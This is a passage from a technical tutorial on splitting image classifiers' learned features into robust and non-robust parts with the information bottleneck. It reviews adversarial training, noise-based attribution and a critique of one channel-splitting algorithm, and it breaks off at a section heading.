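# Splitting a neural network's learned features into robust and non-robust parts with the information bottleneck

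## Robust features, non-robust features and the information bottleneck

An image classifier takes a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "frog" or "truck". Most current classifiers are neural networks, which are long chains of simple numerical operations (the layers) with weights set by training on labelled examples. The quantities a network computes between the picture and the label are called its features. Robust features still support the right label when the picture changes very slightly, but a change too small for a person to notice can turn non-robust features into evidence for a wrong label. Several procedures try to separate the two kinds, and many of them take their criterion from the information bottleneck, a principle from information theory.

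### Feature maps, channels and the head

A convolutional layer, the usual building block of image networks, slides small filters across its input. Each filter produces a channel, which is a two-dimensional grid of numbers that are high where the filter's pattern matches the input and low elsewhere. A layer's channels are stacked to form its feature map, and a late layer often has several hundred channels. The head is everything after the chosen layer. It turns the feature map into a score for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest score.

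One can cut a network at any layer into two steps, the first mapping the picture X to a feature map Z and the second, called the head, mapping Z to a prediction. Kim, Lee and Ro (2022), in *Distilling Robust and Non-Robust Features in Adversarial Examples by Information Bottleneck*, cut at the last convolutional layer because higher layers hold higher-level concepts. Researchers can then experiment on the features by setting some channels of Z to zero, or adding noise to others, and observing what the head predicts.

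### Adversarial perturbations and adversarial training

An adversarial perturbation is a small change that an attacker makes to an input so that a classifier will get it wrong. The size of the change is usually measured in L∞ or L2. The L∞ size is the largest amount by which any pixel value changes. The L2 size is the Euclidean length of the change, which is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all pixel values.

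The L∞ and L2 limits allow rather different attacks. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of tiny photographs in ten classes. Each picture has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 values in total, which researchers usually scale to lie between 0 and 1. A common L∞ limit is 8/255, about 0.03, and an attacker who changes every value by that much produces a change of L2 size 1.74. Under an L2 limit of 1.74, the same attacker could instead change three values from 0 to 1 and leave the rest unchanged.

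Attackers mostly find damaging perturbations by using the network's gradient, which shows how the loss (the error that training reduces) changes with each pixel value. The simplest attack takes one step of size ε, the perturbation limit, in the direction that raises the loss. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and brings the image back within the limit after each one. Any of these attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to the network's robustness, so accuracy under an attack is only an upper bound on accuracy under the worst perturbation.

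Adversarial training builds the attack into the learning. In place of the average loss on unaltered pictures, it minimises the average of the worst loss within the limit:

min over weights w of E[ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(w; x + δ, y) ]

Here x is a picture, y its true label, δ the perturbation, L the loss, and E the average over the data. In practice the trainer attacks the current network, adjusts the weights on the attacked pictures, and repeats. "Standard training" means training without the attack step. *Improving the Robustness/Accuracy Tradeoff Against Adversarial Attacks Using Information Bottleneck Distillation* (Takahashi, Takeishi and colleagues, 2026) still describes adversarial training as the strongest baseline defence. However, adversarial training substantially reduces accuracy on clean pictures. The paper's CIFAR-10 networks, trained adversarially with guidance from larger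 networks, classify 83 to 84% of clean pictures correctly and about 52% under AutoAttack, a demanding battery of attacks, at the limit of 8/255.

### What makes a feature robust

This literature uses definitions from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They consider a task with two classes, y = +1 and y = −1. A feature f is any function that maps a picture to a number, and they shift and scale it to have mean zero and variance one over the data. Without the scaling, one could make a feature look more useful just by multiplying it by a large constant.

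A feature is *ρ-useful*, for some ρ > 0, if it correlates with the label on average:

E[ y·f(x) ] ≥ ρ

It is *γ-robustly useful*, for some γ > 0, if a correlation of at least γ remains when an attacker makes the worst allowed change to every picture:

E[ min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ

(The original uses an infimum instead of a minimum.) A *useful, non-robust feature* has a ρ clearly above zero, but no γ ≥ 0 satisfies the second bound.

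A small example shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose that the classes are equally common and that one pixel value, measured from its mean, is 0.02·y in 90% of pictures and −0.02·y in the other 10%. Dividing by 0.02 gives a feature with mean zero and variance one, f(x) = 50x. Its usefulness, which is its correlation with the label, is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. An attacker who can change the pixel value by up to 0.03 can change f by up to 50 × 0.03 = 1.5. If the attacker always shifts f against the label by this amount, the correlation falls to −0.7, so the feature is useful but non-robust.

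If the pixel value had been ±0.5, with the same 90% agreement, the scaled feature would have been f(x) = 2x. Its usefulness is again 0.8, but the same attack lowers this by only 0.06, to 0.74. The feature predicts just as well as before but is larger relative to the perturbation. Robustness depends equally on the attacker's limit. If the attacker can move the value by only 0.01, even the ±0.02 feature keeps a correlation of 0.3 and counts as robust.

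Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, derived the general rule behind this arithmetic. For any weighted sum of pixel values, robust usefulness equals usefulness minus ε times a sensitivity term, which depends on the weights and on how much the data vary along them. He also showed that a feature can meet the definition of useful and non-robust when all its predictive power comes from a robust component and its fragility comes from added noise. For example, suppose the sturdy ±0.5 feature is mixed in equal parts with a ±0.02 pixel unrelated to the label, and the result is rescaled to variance one. The mixture has a usefulness of about 0.57, which falls to about −0.54 under an attack of 0.03. Ilyas and colleagues accepted the point about their definitions but replied that their experiments rule out such mixtures as the explanation of their results. The difficulty remains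 for anyone who wants to sort channels, because a channel responds to many details of a picture at once and may well be such a mixture.

Standard training does not discriminate between the two kinds of feature. Anything that correlates with the label lowers the loss.

### Splitting the data, splitting the network

Ilyas and colleagues could not delete features from photographs directly, so they tested their idea by building modified datasets. To make a robust version of CIFAR-10, they used an adversarially trained network as a filter. For each training picture, they started from an unrelated picture and altered it until the network's penultimate-layer activations, the last values before the class scores, matched those of the original. The altered picture therefore gained the features the robust network relied on, while its other features came from a picture unrelated to the label. A new network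 given only standard training on these images was accurate and fairly resistant to attack. When they repeated the procedure with a standardly trained network as the filter, the new network had good accuracy but almost no resistance.

Their other construction isolates the non-robust features. They perturbed each picture slightly until a standard network assigned it to a target class, then relabeled it as that class. To a person, every label in the new dataset looks wrong. They trained networks on this dataset and tested them on unmodified CIFAR-10 pictures, where random guessing gives 10% accuracy.

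| Training data | Accuracy on the unmodified test set |
|---|---|
| Original CIFAR-10 | 95.3% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, target class random | 63.3% |
| Perturbed and relabelled, target class set by a fixed rule | 43.7% |

The lowest figure, 43.7%, is the most informative. With random targets, a little robust signal can leak into the new labels, as Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge. Under a fixed rule, the robust features consistently indicate the wrong class, so relying on them can only lower test accuracy. The 43.7% must therefore come from something else, most likely the tiny perturbations. Ilyas and colleagues conclude that non-robust features alone support real generalisation, though *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) and *Non-Robust Features are Not Always Useful in One-Class Classification* (2024) dispute how widely those features are useful. Some attacks may also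 bypass such features. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) uses the term "adversarial bugs" for perturbations that exploit a blind spot of one particular set of weights.

Those experiments divide a dataset, whereas the procedures examined below divide the activations inside one network and need a test that applies to a channel or a unit. For example, Kim and colleagues tune a level of noise for each channel and sort the channels by how much noise they tolerate. Tolerating random noise differs from surviving the worst allowed perturbation, so the *robust part* that a procedure returns may not consist of robust features as defined above, and the *non-robust part* may not consist of non-robust features.

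### Mutual information and the bottleneck objective

Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. For a representation Z and a label Y,

I(Z;Y) = Σ p(z,y) · log₂( p(z,y) / (p(z)·p(y)) )

where the sum runs over all pairs of values (an integral replaces it when the values are continuous). If Z and Y are independent, the fraction is always one and the mutual information is zero. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit. A label with ten equally common classes contains log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, so no representation can carry more than that about it. In the two-class example above the label contains one bit, and a pixel whose sign agrees with it 90% of the time carries 0.53 bits about it.

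Tishby, Pereira and Bialek (1999), in *The information bottleneck method*, used this quantity to say what the relevant part of a signal is. Their example is speech. A transcript takes orders of magnitude fewer bits than the sound wave and loses nothing about the words, so if the words are what matters, one can throw the rest away. In general one looks for a representation Z of the input X that solves

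max I(Z;Y) − β·I(Z;X)

The first term rewards information about the label. The second charges for every bit that Z retains about the input, whether or not that bit helps, and β ≥ 0 is the price. (Tishby and colleagues attached β to the prediction term instead, so a large β in their paper means less compression.)

At β = 0 there is no penalty for copying the whole picture into Z. As β rises, a detail has to provide more information about the label to offset the penalty for storing it. In the two-class example, the sign of the pixel takes one bit to store and provides 0.53 bits about the label, so if the only options are to keep the sign or drop it, it is worth keeping as long as β stays below 0.53. If β is too high, Z loses the label itself. *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck* (Alemi, Fischer and colleagues, 2016) replaced the two information terms with bounds that a neural network can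 optimise, and reported this effect on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. The best networks had β between 0.001 and 0.01 and kept roughly 10 to 100 bits per picture. Once β passed about 0.01, the error rose sharply because Z then held less than the 3.3 bits needed to tell ten digits apart.

### Does compression remove what is fragile?

Adversarial perturbations work through tiny details of a picture, and compression discards details, so a bottleneck may discard non-robust features first. Alemi and colleagues offered a similar intuition. Their network maps each picture to a distribution over possible representations instead of a single point, which should make it harder for a small, idiosyncratic change to get through. In their tests, such networks resisted attacks better than ordinary ones.

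The objective does not guarantee that compression removes non-robust features. Non-robust features are by definition predictive, and the first term rewards whatever is predictive. In the worked example, the ±0.02 pixel and the ±0.5 pixel both carry 0.53 bits about the label and add one bit to I(Z;X), so they earn the same score at every β. A layer can multiply the small difference by 25 before any noise reaches it, which makes the two indistinguishable. Pensia, Jog and Loh (2019) state the general result in *Extracting robust and accurate features via a robust information bottleneck*. The standard bottleneck extracts the same features when the input is stretched or squeezed along any direction, although squeezing makes a feature easier to attack. They therefore added a penalty for how strongly the distribution of Z reacts to small changes in X. They also proved that a bound on this sensitivity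 limits I(Z;X), so robustness in their sense brings compression with it. The hopeful argument depends on the converse, that compression brings robustness.

Training does not reliably discard a fragile feature, even when discarding it would improve the objective. In *A Closer Look at the Adversarial Robustness of Information Bottleneck Models*, Korshunova, Stutz and colleagues (2021) set up a task with two inputs. The sign of the first always gives the label and is hard to flip, while the sign of the second gives it 90% of the time and is easy to flip. An ideal bottleneck would keep only one bit, from the reliable input. The network they trained used both inputs, and shifting the fragile one by 1 was enough to fool it. They list possible causes, such as the approximations in the objective, but do not settle on one.

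The same paper casts doubt on the earlier successes. On MNIST, Korshunova and colleagues found bottleneck networks that scored above 10% against perturbations of up to 0.5 per pixel, which are large enough to turn every image uniform grey. No classifier can beat chance, about 10%, on identical grey images, so the attack must have missed perturbations that would have fooled the networks. When they restarted PGD from many random points, with a limit of 0.2, accuracy fell to zero. On CIFAR-10, under a stronger set of attacks, some bottleneck networks beat the undefended baseline, which scored zero, but the best reached only 15.8% and results varied greatly between training runs, so Korshunova and colleagues called the comparison inconclusive. By contrast, Weingarten, Yakhini and colleagues (2024) report in *Tighter Bounds on the Information Bottleneck with Application to Deep Learning* that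 a more accurate version of the objective improves robustness significantly.

Research on other kinds of compression does not support the idea that compression makes networks robust either. *On the Interaction of Compressibility and Adversarial Robustness* (Barsbey, 2025) shows that networks with a compressible structure can develop a few highly sensitive directions that attackers can use. In *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025), robustness to attack stayed low regardless of the bottleneck layer's width.

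The idea that a bottleneck removes fragile features is thus a hypothesis, and a procedure that relies on it needs to be tested by experiment. Researchers can measure how well each part predicts the label, both on clean images and under attack, and can turn each part back into an image to see what it looks like. Ilyas and colleagues describe non-robust features as incomprehensible to people, and Freitas, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *UNMASK*, identify robust ones with nameable parts such as beaks and wheels, but the formal definitions don't refer to human perception. It also matters whether a different procedure would split the same network's features the same way, because the split could reflect the method rather than the network.

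## Measuring what a feature carries by adding noise to it

The two terms of the bottleneck objective, I(Z;Y) and I(Z;X), depend on the distribution of a network's features over all possible pictures, which nobody can write down. Researchers therefore replace both terms with bounds that a computer can evaluate. A trained network also leaves nothing to compress, because each picture always produces the same features. Adding random noise to the features avoids this problem. The noisier a feature is, the less information about the picture the head receives from it, and a researcher can tune the noise without changing the network's weights. *From independent patches to coordinated attention* (2026) distinguishes such post-hoc bottlenecks from those that are part of a network during its training.

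### Two bounds

Alemi and colleagues derived both bounds for networks that they trained with a bottleneck from the start, but the algebra holds for any noisy features. It relies on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far a distribution q is from a distribution p:

KL[ p ‖ q ] = E_p[ log( p(z) / q(z) ) ]

The average runs over values drawn from p. The divergence is zero if the two distributions are the same and positive otherwise.

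To compute I(Z;Y) exactly, one would need p(y|z), the true probability of each label given the noisy features. The head already provides an estimate of it, q(y|z). Because the divergence between the truth and the estimate can't be negative, using the estimate can only make the information look smaller:

I(Z;Y) ≥ H(Y) + E[ log q(y|z) ]

H(Y) is the entropy of the labels, the number of bits needed to specify one, and the data fix its value. The other term is minus the cross-entropy, the loss that most classifiers are trained to minimise. With ten equally common classes and an average cross-entropy of 0.5 bits, for example, the noisy features carry at least 3.32 − 0.5 = 2.82 bits about the label. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) proves that minimising the cross-entropy also maximises I(Z;Y) itself,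 under assumptions that restrict the problem to the neighbourhood of one input.

The compression term is an average of divergences, one for each picture x:

I(Z;X) = E_x[ KL[ p(z|x) ‖ p(z) ] ]

Here p(z|x) is the distribution of the noisy features for a single picture. The researcher knows it, having chosen the noise. The trouble is p(z), the distribution over all pictures together. Alemi and colleagues replaced it with a simple reference distribution q(z). Multiplying and dividing by q(z) inside the logarithm gives

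I(Z;X) = E_x[ KL[ p(z|x) ‖ q(z) ] ] − KL[ p(z) ‖ q(z) ]

The last term is unknown, but it can only reduce the total, so leaving it out gives an upper bound on I(Z;X).

This derivation requires q(z) to be the same distribution for every picture, which matters a good deal later. The leftover piece starts as an average of log( q(z)/p(z) ) over pictures and features jointly. It becomes −KL[ p(z) ‖ q(z) ] only because the expression doesn't contain x, so averaging over pictures leaves just the distribution p(z). Alemi and colleagues used a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1 in every dimension for q(z). *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) describes the same fixed choice in its review of the method, and *Causal Information Bottleneck Boosts Adversarial Robustness of Deep Neural Network* (2022) uses it in a defence against attacks.

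Since H(Y) is a constant, maximising the bounded objective amounts to minimising

cross-entropy + β · E_x[ KL[ p(z|x) ‖ q(z) ] ]

### Replacing features with noise

Schulz, Sixt and colleagues (2020), in *Restricting the Flow*, turned this objective into an attribution method, which is a way of scoring how much each region of a picture matters to a network's decision. They insert a bottleneck after an intermediate layer of a frozen network. If R is the feature map at that layer, the head receives

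Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε

where ε is Gaussian noise (here ε has nothing to do with the attacker's limit). Each individual activation has its own λ between 0 and 1. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 only noise gets through. The noise has the same mean μ_R and variance σ_R² as that feature has across pictures, so a fully replaced feature still looks normal in size to the later layers. The reference is q(z) = N(μ_R, σ_R²), which is also the same for every picture.

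Both distributions in the KL term are now Gaussian, and the divergence has a closed form. Let r be the activation's distance from its mean in standard deviations. Then one activation contributes

½[ (1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1 ] − ln(1 − λ)

Natural logarithms give the contribution in nats, and dividing by 0.693 converts it to bits. The contribution is zero at λ = 0. At λ = ½, it is 0.46 bits for an activation at its average value and 1.18 bits for one two standard deviations from that average, so unusual activations take more bits to keep.

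The bound is not exact even when R really is Gaussian. If λ is ½ for every picture, the average contribution is 0.64 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.5 bits. The difference of 0.14 bits is the divergence that the bound leaves out, and it can be much larger in practice. When Zhang and colleagues moved the bottleneck in VGG-16, a common image network, from a late layer towards the input, the object that mattered most to the prediction, a broom, gradually faded from the heatmap. They attribute this to the Gaussian reference, which fits early layers badly and so overestimates the information in every feature there.

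To score a picture, Schulz and colleagues start with λ at about 0.993, so that almost everything passes, and take ten optimisation steps on that picture alone. At each step they run ten copies of it with different noise. The KL term falls as noise increases anywhere, while the cross-entropy rises wherever noise destroys evidence for the label. They smooth the mask of λ values during the optimisation to avoid grid-like artefacts. They then add up the KL contributions over all channels at each position to get a heatmap in bits. In one picture, the faces of some monkeys receive up to 3 bits per pixel and a tree next to them receives almost none.

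A second network, the Readout Bottleneck, predicts the mask from feature maps at several depths. It learns from the whole training set and needs no optimisation for each new picture.

### How well the scores held up

Schulz and colleagues compared their heatmaps with ten baselines on two networks, VGG-16 and ResNet-50, both trained on the photograph collection ImageNet. One test used 11,849 pictures in which a human-drawn box marks the object and covers less than a third of the image. For a box of n pixels, they took the heatmap's n highest-scoring pixels and calculated the fraction inside the box. On ResNet-50, the per-picture method scored 0.620, compared with 0.468 for the best baseline and 0.167 for random scores.

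In another test they blanked out the picture tile by tile, once from the highest score down and once from the lowest up. With a good heatmap, the class probability falls quickly in the first case and slowly in the second, so they measured the area between the two curves. On VGG-16 with small tiles, their method's area was 0.582, against 0.555 for the best baseline. On ResNet-50 with larger tiles, the baseline Guided Grad-CAM was ahead by 0.004. That was the only one of six settings, counting the box test, in which a baseline did better.

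They also masked random sets of pixels and checked whether the total score of the masked pixels correlated with the drop in the network's output. Once the masks covered more than 2% of the picture, their method had the highest correlation on both networks. As a sanity check, they replaced the last layer's weights with random numbers, which should change any heatmap that explains the network. Their heatmap's similarity to the original fell by about 0.4, on a scale where 1 means identical. The heatmaps of some older methods hardly changed even when much of the network was random.

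Researchers have also applied this approach to other kinds of network. Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020), in *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, used the same noise and bound on the language model BERT. When they deleted the 11% of words with the highest scores from film reviews, the probability of the original class fell by 0.229, compared with 0.090 for the better of two rival methods. On a set of news articles, though, both rivals did slightly better at the same percentage of deleted words. *TIB* (2026) applies the approach to a model that matches pictures with captions, keeping the ten-step optimisation for each sample and adding a learned variance for each sample.

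These results are good evidence that the scores show which places a network relies on. They are weaker evidence that the scores can separate robust features from non-robust ones. Schulz and colleagues sum over the channels before testing, so the tests don't check how the scores rank channels, and none of the tests uses an adversarial perturbation.

### What heavy noise means in this method

If the KL term for a region is zero, the head received only noise from it and still gave the right answer. According to Schulz and colleagues, this guarantees that the network doesn't need the region for that prediction, though it may still use the region when there is no noise.

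A region can be highly informative even when the network doesn't need it. If two parts of a picture carry the same evidence, the method lets through the least information by keeping one and adding heavy noise to the other. Khakzar, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found this with chest X-rays in *Explaining COVID-19 and Thoracic Pathology Model Predictions by Identifying Informative Input Features*. For a network that detects the highest severity grade, the original method marked two lung regions as sufficient, although other regions had the same grade. They then looked for the smallest set of features whose removal leaves the network unable to predict. This version marked every region with the highest grade, along with one of a lower grade. Heavy noise on a feature in the original method therefore shows only that the network doesn't need that feature given the others, and the feature may still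 be predictive.

The per-picture optimisation also affects accuracy, which Schulz and colleagues measured for ResNet-50 with the noise in place at several values of β. Without a bottleneck, the network gets 76.0% right. In the table, k is the number of activations in the feature map.

| β | Mask optimised for each picture | Mask predicted by the readout network |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01/k | 100.0% | 76.1% |
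| 0.1/k | 96.3% | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 100.0% | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 98.4% | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 42.7% | 30.2% |

Discarding information raises the classifier's accuracy from 76% to 100% here because the cross-entropy contains the correct label, which the optimisation can use to find and suppress whatever favours other classes. Schulz and colleagues describe this as removing negative evidence. It is harmless for a heatmap, but it doesn't show that the surviving features alone predict the label with 100% accuracy, because the mask also carries information about the label, a problem known as label leakage. The readout network doesn't receive the label of a test picture, and its accuracy barely exceeds the original 76% even at the smallest β. Kim and colleagues also tune their noise against the correct label, so the same caution applies to their accuracies.

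### Adding noise without removing the signal

Kim and colleagues build on this method. They also freeze a network (an adversarially trained one in their main experiments), add noise to a layer, and minimise cross-entropy plus β times a KL term, but they change the form of the noise and the reference distribution.

Their noisy features are

Z_I = f_l(X) + σ·ε

where f_l(X) is the feature map of picture X at layer l and ε is standard Gaussian noise. There is one noise level σ for each channel, where Schulz and colleagues have one λ for each activation. The signal stays at full strength however large σ becomes.

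Mixing in noise instead of adding it makes little difference to the information. Dividing Schulz and colleagues' mixture by λ gives R + ((1 − λ)/λ)·ε, which is the original feature plus noise. Rescaling a quantity doesn't change its mutual information with anything else, so each λ above zero has an equivalent σ. For example, λ = ½ corresponds to adding noise with the same standard deviation as the feature. However, the mixture keeps the numbers that reach the head in their usual range, while strong additive noise pushes them far outside it, and the head may fail for that reason alone. Additive noise can still give a valid upper bound on the mutual information. *Adversarial Information Bottleneck* (2021) describes a method by Kolchinsky that obtains one by adding noise of variance 1 to the features.

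The new reference distribution has larger consequences. Kim and colleagues define

q_σ(Z) = N( f_l(X), σ² )  and  p(Z|X) = N( f_l(X), σ_z² )

where σ_z² is the channel variance. Both distributions are centred on the features of the picture at hand. In the divergence between two Gaussians, the means enter only through their difference, which here is zero. Each channel therefore contributes

½[ σ_z²/σ² + ln( σ²/σ_z² ) − 1 ]

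The corresponding formula for Schulz and colleagues' method includes a term, λ²r², for how unusual the activation is. Kim and colleagues' formula has no such term and depends only on the ratio of the noise level to the channel's spread.

### Does the new penalty measure information?

The upper bound on I(Z;X) does not apply to Kim and colleagues' method, because the bound requires a reference distribution that is the same for every picture, and theirs changes with the picture. They don't draw this conclusion, but it follows from their formulas.

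To illustrate the failure, suppose a channel's activations are Gaussian across pictures with variance σ_z². Then ½·log₂(1 + σ_z²/σ²) bits of information per activation get through the noise, and we can compare this amount with the penalty.

| Noise level σ | Information that gets through | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| ¼ σ_z | 2.04 bits | 8.82 bits |
| ½ σ_z | 1.16 bits | 1.16 bits |
| σ_z | 0.50 bits | 0 bits |
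| 2 σ_z | 0.16 bits | 0.46 bits |
| 4 σ_z | 0.04 bits | 1.32 bits |

At σ = σ_z the penalty is zero although half a bit of information still passes, so the penalty can't be an upper bound on that information. As the noise increases above that level, less information passes but the penalty rises.

The general reason is that the divergence bounds less of the information in Z as the reference depends on more. If the reference depends on nothing, the divergence is an upper bound on I(Z;X). *Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2022) describes a variant, the conditional entropy bottleneck, whose reference depends on the label. By the same algebra, the divergence then bounds the information that Z carries about the picture beyond what the label gives, which is still useful. If the reference depends on the picture itself, the divergence bounds only the information that Z carries about the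 picture beyond what the picture gives. That quantity is always zero, so the bound doesn't limit how much information Z carries about the picture.

The derivation in Kim and colleagues' Appendix B doesn't contain this error. It follows Alemi and colleagues line by line, writes the reference as q(Z), and uses the fact that KL[ p(Z) ‖ q(Z) ] can't be negative. The error arises when the main text replaces q(Z) with N( f_l(X), σ² ), which depends on X, so there is no longer a single distribution to compare with p(Z).

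The two terms of the objective are also mismatched. In the derivation, the features that enter the cross-entropy come from p(Z|X), the same distribution whose information the KL term bounds. In the method as Kim and colleagues apply it, the head receives features drawn from q_σ, which has noise level σ, while p(Z|X) has the fixed spread σ_z. Swapping the names of the two distributions wouldn't help, since both have the same picture-dependent centre.

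### What the penalty does instead

The penalty ties each channel's noise level to that channel's spread. It is zero at σ = σ_z and grows in both directions, very steeply as σ approaches zero. The formula fits well with Kim and colleagues' description of the term as making the noisy features resemble the original ones, but it does not fit their statement that β controls how much information flows through.

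The two methods behave differently when β is large. In Schulz and colleagues' method, λ goes to zero everywhere and the features become pure noise. They report a uniform heatmap and a probability of zero for the correct class when β is 1000/k or more. In Kim and colleagues' objective, a very large β makes every σ equal to σ_z, and in the Gaussian example each activation still carries half a bit however much further β rises.

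For moderate β one can work out where a noise level settles. At the minimum of the objective, the slopes of the two terms cancel:

β·(σ² − σ_z²)/σ³ = − (change in cross-entropy per unit of σ)

If more noise in a channel raises the cross-entropy, the right-hand side is negative and the noise level σ settles below σ_z. If the head's output doesn't depend on the channel, the right-hand side is zero and σ equals σ_z. The noise level can exceed σ_z only if more noise would reduce the cross-entropy, for instance because the channel pushes the prediction towards a wrong class and noise weakens that effect. This assumes that the optimisation has reached a minimum, which a limited number of steps doesn't guarantee.

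This fits poorly with how Kim and colleagues interpret the result. They argue that a robust feature correlates strongly with the label, that such a feature should stay predictive under a lot of noise, and that a high tuned σ therefore marks a robust channel. (Their criterion compares σ² with the largest channel variance in the layer.) The second claim is plausible, since a signal that is large relative to the noise survives it. But the cross-entropy depends on all the channels together. It can stay low under heavy noise in one channel because that channel's signal is strong, because other channels supply the same evidence, or because the head doesn't use the channel. Schulz and colleagues take heavy noise as a sign that the prediction can do without a feature, and changing the reference distribution doesn't make heavy noise evidence of robustness.

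## From noise levels to robust and non-robust channels

Tuning gives every channel a noise level, and Kim and colleagues then sort the channels into robust and non-robust by comparing these levels with a threshold. Their Algorithm 1 covers both stages and processes one image at a time, so a channel can count as robust for one photograph of a deer and non-robust for another.

### The algorithm step by step

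The algorithm takes an image X, its true label Y and a network with fixed weights. Kim and colleagues used VGG-16 and WRN-28-10, a residual network with 28 layers and ten times the usual number of channels. They had trained both adversarially, using ten-step PGD that could change each pixel value by at most 0.03.

1. Run the picture through the network up to the last convolutional layer. This gives a feature map Z with C channels, each of them a grid of H × W activations.
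2. Compute the channel variance σ_z² of every channel.
3. Give every channel an adjustable number s, starting at zero, and set its noise level to σ = ln(1 + eˢ). This function, called softplus, keeps σ positive whatever value s takes.
4. Draw Gaussian noise ε, add σ·ε to the feature map, and let the head predict from the result.
5. Compute the loss given below.
6. Adjust every s to lower the loss, then go back to step 4 with fresh noise. Do this 200 times, using Adam (a common variant of gradient descent) with a learning rate of 0.1.
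7. Set the threshold T to the largest channel variance, T = max(σ_z²).
8. Assign every channel with σ² > T to the robust part and all other channels to the non-robust part.
9. Multiply Z by a mask of zeros and ones to get the robust part Z_r, and by the opposite mask to get the non-robust part Z_nr.

The loss in step 5 is

L = −log q(Y | Z + σ·ε) + β · ½ Σ_k [ σ_z,k²/σ_k² + ln( σ_k²/σ_z,k² ) − 1 ]

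where k runs over the channels and q is the probability that the head gives to the true label. The penalty is a modified form of the one in Schulz and colleagues' attribution method.

The noise is used only to choose the channels. Each part keeps the original, noise-free activations in its own channels and has zeros in the rest, so Z_r + Z_nr = Z. When the head predicts from one part alone, it receives a feature map with many channels set to zero, which may be unlike any it was trained on.

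Starting s at zero gives σ = ln 2 ≈ 0.69, so σ² ≈ 0.48. If the largest channel variance is below 0.48, every channel starts above the threshold, and the tuning has to lower σ for those that belong in the non-robust part. Two hundred steps are enough to do this. Random variation is a bigger concern, because the algorithm as written draws one noise sample per step, whereas Schulz and colleagues average over ten.

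Kim and colleagues set β to 0.3 for VGG-16 on all three datasets. For WRN-28-10 they used 0.5 on CIFAR-10, 1.0 on SVHN (photographs of house numbers) and 0.3 on Tiny-ImageNet (64 × 64 photographs in 200 classes). They chose these values after measuring how accurately each part predicts at different values of β, so any gap in accuracy between the two parts partly reflects the choice of β.

### The reasons for the threshold

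Kim and colleagues call T the "maximum tolerance" and describe it as the largest variation that changes to the image produce in the features. They reason that an attack shouldn't affect a channel that stays predictive under more noise than T. If a channel's tuned noise level is low, the head can predict correctly only while the channel stays close to its original value, and they assume that a strong attack would push it further than that.

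However, Algorithm 1 computes T from a single, unaltered picture, so σ_z² can only describe how much a channel varies across the positions of its grid. In its usual layout, VGG-16 halves the grid four times before the last convolutional layer, so a 32 × 32 picture leaves a 2 × 2 grid, and each variance is computed from four numbers. The variance is low for a channel that responds strongly but evenly across the picture and high for one that responds to just one corner, but neither value shows how far an attacker could change the channel's response.

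The tuned noise level is also only loosely linked to correlation. Kim and colleagues start from the definition of usefulness, E[ y·f(x) ], and note that this correlation is a covariance between label and feature, so they treat the noise level as a measure of an intermediate channel's correlation with the label. But a covariance describes a whole dataset, while Algorithm 1 tunes σ on one picture with one label, which has no correlation to measure. The algorithm's definition of "robust" is also narrower than the one it borrows. It counts a channel as robust if the channel's tuned noise variance, for this picture and this label, exceeds the largest channel variance in the layer.

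### A worked example

This table gives hypothetical noise levels for a layer with three channels after tuning. The penalties are in nats and don't yet include the factor β.

| Channel | Channel variance σ_z² | Tuned σ² | Penalty | Part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.89 | robust |
| 2 | 0.09 | 0.07 | 0.02 | non-robust |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | non-robust |

The largest channel variance is 0.25, so T = 0.25 and only channel 1 passes. Its penalty is

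½ [ 0.04/0.60 + ln( 0.60/0.04 ) − 1 ] = ½ [ 0.07 + 2.71 − 1 ] = 0.89

At β = 0.3, this adds 0.27 to the loss. The robust part is channel 1's activations with the other two channels set to zero, and the non-robust part is the reverse.

Channel 3 is classed as non-robust because its σ² equals the threshold T, and the algorithm requires σ² to be strictly larger than T for a robust channel. A rounding error in the last step could have put it in the robust part.

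The threshold is the same for all channels, although the penalty pulls each channel's noise variance towards that channel's own variance. If channel 1 had ended at a noise variance of σ² = 0.20, five times its channel variance, it would still have failed. A channel with variance 0.24 would pass at σ² = 0.26 with hardly any penalty.

### What passing the threshold means

Under Kim and colleagues' loss and threshold, a channel passes only if adding more noise to it would lower the cross-entropy loss on the true label. This condition, which they don't derive themselves, is stricter than tolerance of noise. At a stationary point, the slopes of the cross-entropy and the penalty cancel, so a channel's noise level can exceed σ_z only if more noise would reduce the cross-entropy. Every channel that passes has σ² > T ≥ σ_z², so its noise level does exceed σ_z.

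If the noise levels in the worked example are stationary with β = 0.3, the cross-entropy must change by −0.36 per unit of σ for channel 1, by +0.32 for channel 2 and not at all for channel 3. More noise in channel 1 would then help the head predict the true label, more noise in channel 2 would hinder it, and more noise in channel 3 would have no effect.

Channel 3 behaves like a channel that the head does not use. Such a channel tolerates any amount of noise, so by Kim and colleagues' reasoning it ought to be robust. The algorithm puts it in the non-robust part because the penalty moves σ² towards σ_z² and nothing counters it. The non-robust part therefore contains both channels that the prediction depends on and channels that contribute nothing to it. Ilyas and colleagues define non-robust features as useful, which an unused channel need not be.

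The label "non-robust" is better justified for channels like channel 2. If random noise in a channel raises the loss on the true label, an attacker would gain by shifting that channel. But whether the attacker can shift it far enough depends on the layers before it, and the algorithm tunes the noise without testing how those layers respond to a perturbation. The non-robust part could therefore include a channel that is essential to the prediction but very hard to shift with small changes to the image.

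### The price of passing

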